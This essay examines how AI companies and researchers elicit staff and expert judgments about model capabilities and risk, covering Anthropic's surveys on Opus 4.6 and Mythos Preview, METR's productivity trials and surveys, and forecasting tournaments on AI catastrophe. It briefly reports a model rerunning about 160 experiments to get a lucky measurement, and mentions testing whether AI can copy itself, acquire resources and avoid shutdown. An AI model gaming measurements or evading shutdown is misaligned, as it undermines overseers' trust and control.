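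METR regarded the sample size as a minor issue. If 17% of all technical staff thought the model qualified, there would still be a 5% chance that a random sample of sixteen contained none of them, so a unanimous answer could miss a sizeable minority. METR recommended asking more people and publishing how long each had used the model and with what access. These details matter because some of the sixteen had used versions of Opus 4.6 from before its training was complete. A larger sample would give a better estimate of what staff believe, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

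METR had general doubts about calibration, and was especially sceptical that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better scaffolding. Offering more answer options wouldn't make that easier to judge.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

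This makes METR's agreement weak support for the survey. Most of the reassuring evidence came from the months after the release, and a company won't have such evidence when it decides whether to release its next model. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing from it.

### The same question two months later

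Anthropic surveyed eighteen people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. The company didn't follow up on these answers. It suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would lower the numbers, as one had for Opus 4.6.

Five of eighteen people (28%) said yes about Mythos Preview, compared with five of sixteen (31%) who at first said yes about Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was clearly stronger on the tasks that could still rank the two models, so we might have expected a larger share to say yes. With samples this small, the surveys could have missed a considerable rise in the share of all staff who would say yes. Many of the yes answers in both surveys may also have come from people who misunderstood the question. If so, the company should fix the question.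 It could ask a few employees to explain in their own words what it means before sending it to the rest.

Anthropic's interpretation is also hard to disprove, because the company can take a few yes answers as evidence that the model falls short and a larger number as a sign that staff probably misunderstood the question. A company can guard against this by writing down before the survey what it would conclude from each result. For example, it could promise to run a full trial of the model if more than a fifth of staff still said yes after everyone had answered the clarifying question.

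More detailed results for Mythos Preview came out with the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Most staff didn't expect Mythos Preview to become a full replacement within three months. Staff were almost evenly divided on whether it could handle ambiguous week-long tasks by then, but thought it probably could handle clearly scoped ones. These narrower questions are more useful than the one about replacement, because people are less likely to interpret them differently and the company could test the answers.

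### A fourfold gain in productivity

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. (A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary average is 5.) In the system card for Opus 4.7, the company described the survey as an informal Slack poll with 130 responses from people who chose to take part. They picked from fixed options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have pulled their answers towards that figure.

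Anthropic gave two main reasons not to be alarmed by the figure, even though its threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. More productive staff don't speed up research by the same factor, because they still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. The company estimated that the pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times larger. It also warned that quick reactions to such a question shouldn't be expected to give reliable figures, partly because many employees now do different work from what they did when models were weaker.

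In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the fourfold figure measured. He distinguished four things it might mean:

- how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be equally useful to the company
- how many times more employees the company would need without AI
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
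- what share of the work AI does

The answers can differ widely for the same person. Imagine an engineer who spends 10 hours of her week in meetings and 30 hours writing code with a model. Without the model, the code would take her 150 hours, so her week's work would take 160 hours instead of 40, a fourfold gain. But 120 of those 150 hours would go to charts and small tools that she made only because they were so easy to make with the model. If they are worth as much to the company as 20 hours of her ordinary work, the week's output is worth 60 hours of work without AI, and she is only 1.5 times as productive.

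Greenblatt's rough guess for the first of his four measures was 1.55. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The difference affects whether the model crosses the company's threshold. In Greenblatt's simple model, if staff work L times as fast with the same computing power, research on better algorithms goes L^0.55 times as fast. He assumes that this research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. A true fourfold gain would then make overall progress

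⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

times as fast. With a gain of 1.55, the result is only about 1.2. Greenblatt also considered exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, a fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast, enough to cross the threshold by itself.

Anthropic must have meant something else, because it thought staff would need to be about 40 times as productive for progress to double. In Greenblatt's model this requires an exponent of about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible. He suggested that the company publish its reasoning or show it to outside reviewers. He also raised the possibility that the poll mostly captured people's general impressions and so doesn't correspond to any particular measure. In that case the company had no good reason to put it into a formula.

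Greenblatt asked for the exact wording, the time people spent answering, and the views of named leaders such as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Ideally, an outside organisation would run the same survey at several companies. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different measures and take an interest in forecasting than from a representative sample. METR wanted more respondents. Both can be right, because they are trying to learn different things. A company that wants to know how much time a model saves a typical employee should ask a random sample about tasks they did last week. But most employees see only their own part of the work, so the company may do better to ask a few people who have studied the question if it wants to know how much the model speeds up its research as a whole.

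Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* was worded more clearly. Employees could choose options such as "I get 0-20% more done in the same time" or "I get less done than before", which hold working time constant and let employees report a drop in productivity. But the wording leaves unclear whether making a chart that nobody needed counts as getting more done, and employees had to remember how productive they had been twelve months earlier.

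### What replaced the survey

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview survey but relied mainly on a less formal assessment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. The officer talked to employees, watched how research was going and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and it held its conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model.

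An officer who talks to many colleagues can notice misunderstandings and weigh the opinions of people who know the model well. But an outsider can't count the answers, see who disagreed or check whether the officer's past judgements were right. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey in detail only because that survey used a questionnaire.

Anthropic described several of the model's failures so that outsiders could examine the reasons for the company's judgement. In one, a user asked for a tutorial and found four factual errors in it, even after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving a program, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic thought better scaffolding generally wouldn't prevent such mistakes, since several employees had been working on these problems for months.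 But the company picked the examples to illustrate the model's limitations, so they can't show how often it fails.

The company also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. This is some evidence that staff overestimate a model in the first weeks of use. However, the company acknowledged that it mostly checked positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

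Later releases partly depended on the same judgement. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, a weaker model should too. This reasoning is sensible, but if the officer was wrong about Mythos Preview, the error could carry over to the models the company compared with it.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the second report but had not.

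It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted METR's advice on surveys. The Mythos Preview survey had only two more people than the one before and kept the 50% cut-off. METR had sent the company its list of objections about two weeks before the Mythos Preview system card came out, but had not yet published its review. By September, when the company released Mythos 5.1, it was again relying mainly on people's experience of using the model at work, so better answer options may matter less to its decision.

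OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds that would also be hard to apply without asking staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines one by comparing a model's impact to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) includes a threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development. If either company asks its researchers whether a model has reached such a threshold, it will face Greenblatt's problem, because a researcher could compare the model with an assistant by hours saved, lines of code or results.

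### Statements about catastrophe

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI company in London, asked its employees how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and the typical answer was well above 50%. The question had no time limit, so the answers could not be scored even if humanity survived to 2100, because extinction could still come later. If extinction did happen, nobody would be alive to score them. Conjecture was also founded to reduce this risk, so the people who join it are likely to think the risk is high.

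A question with a date is easier to score. Suppose a company asked its staff whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 90% said yes. The question could be resolved if someone named a panel to decide what counts as a Nobel-level discovery. But 90% is the share of staff who said yes, not the probability they give the event. Those who said yes might all put the chance at 55%, or all at 99%. And since everyone answered about the same event, we will learn little from its one outcome about how well calibrated the staff are.

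| Statement | Could anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Only if someone does the scaffolding work and then tests the model |
| Mythos Preview can already replace one | Yes, after a trial with an agreed standard |
| Mythos Preview makes staff four times as productive | Only after choosing one meaning and measuring it |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is "very low" | No, because it has no number and no end date |
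| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Yes, if a panel agrees to judge it |
| AI will cause human extinction | No |

The fourth statement matters most for safety. We can't score it directly, but we can score some of the beliefs it rests on. If staff are badly calibrated about what models can do in three months, we should put less trust in a judgment of "very low" that depends on those beliefs.

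### Rewriting the three-month question

To make the Opus 4.6 question resolvable, the company first has to say what would count as replacing a researcher. It could commit to the following trial:

> Three engineers will spend three months improving the scaffolding and tools for Opus 4.6. The model will then do twenty week-long assignments, picked at random from those that entry-level researchers finished last year, using the company's code as it was before each assignment began. Three senior researchers will grade the model's work and the original work without knowing which is which. The model passes if the graders accept at least as many of its assignments as of the entry-level researchers'.

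The staff could then answer in any of three ways.

The company could ask staff, "What is the percentage chance that Opus 4.6 will pass the trial?" and provide an empty box for the answer. To see how much the wording matters, it could ask half the staff about passing and the other half about failing. If the first group gives an average of 10% for passing and the second gives 80% for failing, the two wordings imply a 10% and a 20% chance of passing. People lose nothing by answering carelessly, but the percentages are useful even if the company never runs the trial, because staff can still tell from its description what they are estimating.

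In a matching choice, the company gives each employee a list of choices between $1,000 if the model passes and a draw with a known chance of winning $1,000. The chances in successive rows might be 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The company then picks one row at random, honors the employee's choice in it, and pays any winnings once the trial ends.

This gives her a reason to think about the answer and report it honestly, whatever her attitude to risk. It doesn't remove the effect of her shares, but that effect is probably small for this question. If a pass would make her 10% richer, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she will act as if her 10% belief were about 9.2%. A dislike of unknown odds could matter more, so the company should also offer her tickets that pay if the model fails. The company should exclude the three engineers and the graders, who could otherwise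 change the result to win their bets.

In a **scored forecast**, the employee writes a percentage, as in the first version, and the company tells her that she has the best chance of winning a prize if she reports what she really believes. It shows her the payment table only if she asks, because of how the Pittsburgh students reacted to one. After the trial, the company scores everyone and keeps the record. If the model fails, an employee who said 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 and one who said 45% has a squared error of 0.2025.

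One result is weak evidence of anyone's calibration, so the company should ask staff several questions about each model. It could base these on the staff's own comments. Respondents thought Opus 4.6 had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, revising its plans, keeping track of large codebases and finding simple solutions. The company could ask for a forecast about each of these problems, such as whether the graders will accept at least ten of the model's twenty assignments without asking for a simpler solution.

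Five questions on each of four models would give the company twenty results. Suppose staff gave each event a 10% chance and two happened. If the true rate were 30%, the chance of two or fewer happening would be only about 3.5%, so the company could be fairly confident that its staff weren't underestimating the models that badly. Questions about the same model tend to come out the same way, so in practice the company would need more than twenty questions.

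Each trial's main expense is nine months of engineers' time. To save money, the company could collect forecasts for every model, then choose at random which models to test and cancel the forecasts for the rest. Staff wouldn't know in advance which forecasts would count, so they would have a reason to take all of them seriously. A trial that began when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 would have ended in May, too late to inform that release but early enough to show how much weight to give the same people's forecasts when Opus 4.8 was ready.

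## A field trial and a preference question about AI's effect on work

METR's doubts about how well Anthropic's staff judge AI's effects on their own work came from its trials with software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these, with 16 experienced developers. They expected AI tools to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought the tools had saved them 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

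### How the trial worked

The developers had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They timed their own work, and most recorded their screens so the researchers could check for cheating.

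Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ log F,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast is then e^β − 1, which came to 19%. The confidence interval, which METR (2026) gives in a later update, runs from 2% to 39%. The size of the slowdown is therefore very uncertain, but the developers' error is not. Even if AI added only 2% to their time, their estimate of a 20% saving was 22 percentage points too optimistic.

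They could have avoided the slowdown, because they were free to ignore the AI tools on any task. In the labelled recordings, they used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they could. This suggests they believed what they told the researchers, although some may have used AI because it made the work easier. One said it "felt like less effort".

The mistake could survive months of experience because a developer does each task only once, so she never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. She may remember the function that the AI wrote in a minute and forget the time she spent correcting it. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output.

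Their forecasts did contain useful information. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down most where they expected the least benefit. So they had some idea of where AI would help most, but their estimates were too optimistic overall. A company with staff like these could trust their ranking of tasks more than their estimate of the average gain.

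### Paying experts for accuracy

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts read a detailed description of the trial while it was still running.

| Group | Payment for accuracy? | Average estimate of AI's effect on time | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before | None described | −24% | |
| Developers, after | None described | −20% | |
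| Economics experts | Yes | −39% | −56% to −26% |
| Machine-learning experts | Yes | −38% | −56% to −20% |
| Measured effect | | +19% | |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. At least one economist did, and predicted that tasks would take 82% longer.

The developers earned $150 an hour however accurate they were. The experts predicted the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, and could earn

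max(0, $50 × (1 − (true ratio − predicted ratio)²)).

About a third of them could earn up to $100 instead of $50. Someone who exactly predicted the 19% slowdown, a ratio of about 0.84, would earn $50, while someone who predicted a 38% saving, a ratio of about 1.61, would earn about $20.

Becker and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule, because the payment can't fall below zero. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 4. Her expected ratio is 2.2, but if she reports that, she will earn nothing. Reporting 1 gives her a 60% chance of $50. The flaw is unlikely to explain the experts' optimism, though, since anyone who was fairly sure of a slowdown would have earned more by predicting one.

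The paid experts did worse than the unpaid developers. This comparison can't show whether the payments hurt accuracy, because the two groups had different knowledge and the experts were not randomly assigned to paid and unpaid versions. The result shows only that a modest payment for accuracy was not enough to prevent a large shared error.

### Newer tools and missing developers

The slowdown was measured among people using early-2025 tools on projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to unfamiliar code, new projects or later models. By autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending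 on the analysis.

METR tried to update the trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026, METR said these figures were unreliable and that the true gains were probably larger.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Over all ten, AI would save 24%. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

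METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant did none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to the group without AI.

Even in these data, developers could partly tell where AI would help. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers held back the most promising tasks, which may have reduced this difference too.

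One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and compare two models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design can't measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI, which is what Anthropic asked its staff to estimate.

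The direction of people's errors can also change with the task. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. It reports that developers did a small standard task 56% faster with Copilot but estimated a gain of only about 35%. A company therefore can't correct its staff's estimates by subtracting the roughly 40 points by which METR's developers overestimated their gain.

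### Asking 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much AI increased the speed of their work and, separately, its value, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold on three questions about value.

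METR expected speed to exceed value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Faster coding can also cause delays elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity more than software output. With agents, code reviewers became a bottleneck.

People also answered two of the value questions inconsistently. One asked how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and the other asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR designed the second so that someone who answered "twice as long" to the first should say about half, but the answers differed noticeably. Someone who gives two different figures for almost the same quantity probably doesn't have a precise belief about it.

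Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure is close to what the developers in the 2025 trial had expected, which was to save 24% of their time and so work about 1.3 times as fast. The respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so their memories of March 2025 may be accurate. But the similar figures are no evidence that people's views of early-2025 tools had moved towards what the trial measured.

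METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leaned weakly towards thinking that its employees were more realistic because they knew about the earlier overestimates, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

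More generally, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity gave more positive results than studies with objective measures. A twofold gain may still be realistic for some groups. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's researchers probably gained more than that from coding agents, because contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

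The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who use AI most may have been more willing to answer. About 70% of respondents were paid for taking part, but METR had no true answers to score their responses against.

### What a month without AI is worth

METR also asked how much money people would want in return for losing their AI tools, which economists call their willingness to accept. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month.

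This question resembles Savage's method because it infers how useful people find AI from a hypothetical choice between AI and money. But the answer isn't a probability, and unlike the choice between Savage's two eggs, it depends on more than beliefs. Someone who would pay to keep AI may believe it makes her more productive, or she may just hate writing routine code.

At first sight, the answer agrees well with the stated gains. If AI multiplies the value of someone's work by 1.4, losing AI would reduce that value by 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%. If AI doubles the value, losing it would halve it. Someone whose income equals the full value of her work should therefore be willing to give up between 29% and 50% of that income to keep AI.

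METR nevertheless considers the evidence weak. When most employees produce more, the gains go to their employers. Suppose an engineer earns $10,000 a month and would still earn it if she worked more slowly for a month without AI. Her employer might lose $5,000 worth of output, while she would lose some convenience and perhaps some of her manager's approval. If she would pay $2,900 to keep the AI for that month, we learn little about how much output she thinks would be lost. A freelancer who charges by the job would have a much better reason to base her answer on productivity.

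The answers also varied widely, and some people said they would pay more than their estimated wage. METR didn't know their real salaries, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate them from each person's employer and location. Nobody was actually going to lose access to AI or any money, so people had no reason to think hard about the question.

METR suggests that a future survey should actually take away people's access for a month with some probability. For example, a company could ask each employee for the lowest payment she would accept, then pick one employee in twenty and apply Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's method, with random offers between $0 and $10,000. An employee whose real price is $2,900 but who says $5,000 would miss offers between those amounts, which she would have liked to accept. Her expected loss is about $11 (0.05 × 0.21 × $1,050). That is small, but she would lose nothing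 by exaggerating in a hypothetical survey.

Taking access away would also let the company check the answers. If two employees name the same price and only one gets a high enough offer, which of them works without AI is random, so the company can compare what they produce. It would need many such pairs to learn much.

METR also suggests asking employers what they would accept, to address who gets the benefit, and asking people about other useful tools. If someone would also give up 29% of her salary to keep her calendar, we learn little about AI from her answer about it.

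### Honest answers based on mistaken beliefs

Making the choice real would not have corrected the beliefs of the developers in the 2025 trial. Suppose one of them takes on a fixed-price job that would need 100 hours without AI, and values her time at $100 an hour. She thinks AI will save her 20 hours, worth $2,000, so she turns down an offer of $1,900 to work without it. Her choice accurately reveals her belief, but if the belief is wrong and AI makes the job take 119 hours, she has given up $1,900 and worked 19 extra hours.

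A bonus for an accurate final estimate might have helped a little, by leading some developers to compare their forecasts with the times they had recorded for every task. But each developer had only about fifteen tasks, so the comparison would have given a rough answer at best. The researchers needed all 246 tasks and random assignment to estimate the effect, and even then the interval was wide. A company would probably improve its staff's beliefs more by running such a trial and showing them the result than by using a better payment formula.

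The trial didn't test calibration in the strict sense, because nobody gave a probability. A developer who forecast a 24% time saving might have been almost certain that AI would help, or might have thought there was a one-in-three chance that it would slow her down. The researchers could have tested calibration by asking developers, before each coin toss, for the probability that the task would take more than two hours if they could use AI, and the probability if they couldn't. They could then have scored whichever forecast applied against each of the 246 outcomes.

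The participants also differed from the people whose beliefs matter for AI companies' safety reports. The machine-learning experts included some staff of leading AI companies, but Becker and colleagues don't report those staff members' forecasts separately. The developers worked on open-source projects. Academics and students were the largest group in the 2026 survey.

An employee who overestimates a model's usefulness could overestimate or underestimate its danger. If she overestimates how much it helps her, she will probably also overestimate how close it is to replacing a researcher, which would make her company more cautious about crossing that threshold. But if she overestimates how well it finds faults in the company's safeguards, she may put the chance of an incident too low.

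## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

METR could show the developers in its trial that they were wrong because it could time their work. Nobody can run a similar check now on forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. At best, a company can test its staff on questions that resolve soon and hope that those who do well also judge distant dangers well. Forecasting tournaments have tested part of this assumption, though on specialists and skilled amateurs in general rather than on AI company staff.

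### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Williams counts 89 superforecasters, and the other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons.

The institute gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. For forecasts about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, so participants earned more if they correctly predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, regardless of what actually happens.

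The table shows median answers from a summary by Rose Hadshar. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The "best predictors" are the top 20% of each group by reciprocal score.

| Caused by AI | AI experts (about 30) | Superforecasters (88) | Best predictors among AI experts (5) | Best predictors among superforecasters (16) |
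|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 1.82% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.088% |

People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. If that skill also makes people accurate about the distant future, we should lean towards the lower figures. But the superforecasters scored higher only because they predicted each other better, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so they may already know each other's opinions. The low figures for AI experts also come from only five people.

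Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

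The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs and faced little risk that results would ever embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits the second explanation, but it doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong, because someone can coherently expect a quiet decade followed by a disaster.

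The sample also limits how far the gap generalizes to other experts. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An AI company that invites volunteers to forecast disasters could easily get a similarly unrepresentative group.

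When members of the public gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower, a change large enough to turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably more consistent, but nobody had tested them. A company could test its own staff by randomly assigning half to answer in odds and half in percentages.

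### Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

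| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four questions depended on how fast the same technology improved, so the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is closer to that of a single question than to that of four independent ones. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view.

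Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Someone who assumed from the AI results that forecasters always underestimate change, and raised these forecasts to correct for it, would have made them worse.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For the same reason, the questions are a poor test of recognizing when something is about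 to change quickly, which is the skill that matters most for AI risk.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A company can get the same kind of benefit at no cost by taking the median of its staff's forecasts, as long as their errors are not all in the same direction.

The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their long-run risk estimates and found that the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasters' accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer either the 12% or the 2% estimate.

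Short-run skill may still be relevant, because a few dozen questions measure skill poorly, and a noisy measure makes real correlations look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.2. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

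### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

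Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments, while a no would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for several more years without gaining these abilities. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap on average only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

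An example from the paper shows how little a good crux may change a forecast. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%. She gives some event a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. These figures are coherent, since 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. Even the higher estimate is far below the concerned group's.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. The groups gave similar chances of AI exceeding human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes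 slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

If AI company staff disagree for similar reasons, scoring their forecasts for next year won't settle who is right about a catastrophe. A company could still ask each employee for conditional probabilities before it runs an important test. For example, an employee might put the risk at 10% overall, 30% if the model passes and 5% if it fails, and give the model a 20% chance of passing. The company can check that these figures are consistent, and if the model passes, the company will already have her estimate of the risk in that case.

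### Expert panels up to 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the aim is to track what experts and the public believe about AI and why. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

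The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will, even though the first expert sees no chance that a majority will choose it. The institute corrected its post after readers pointed out the problem.

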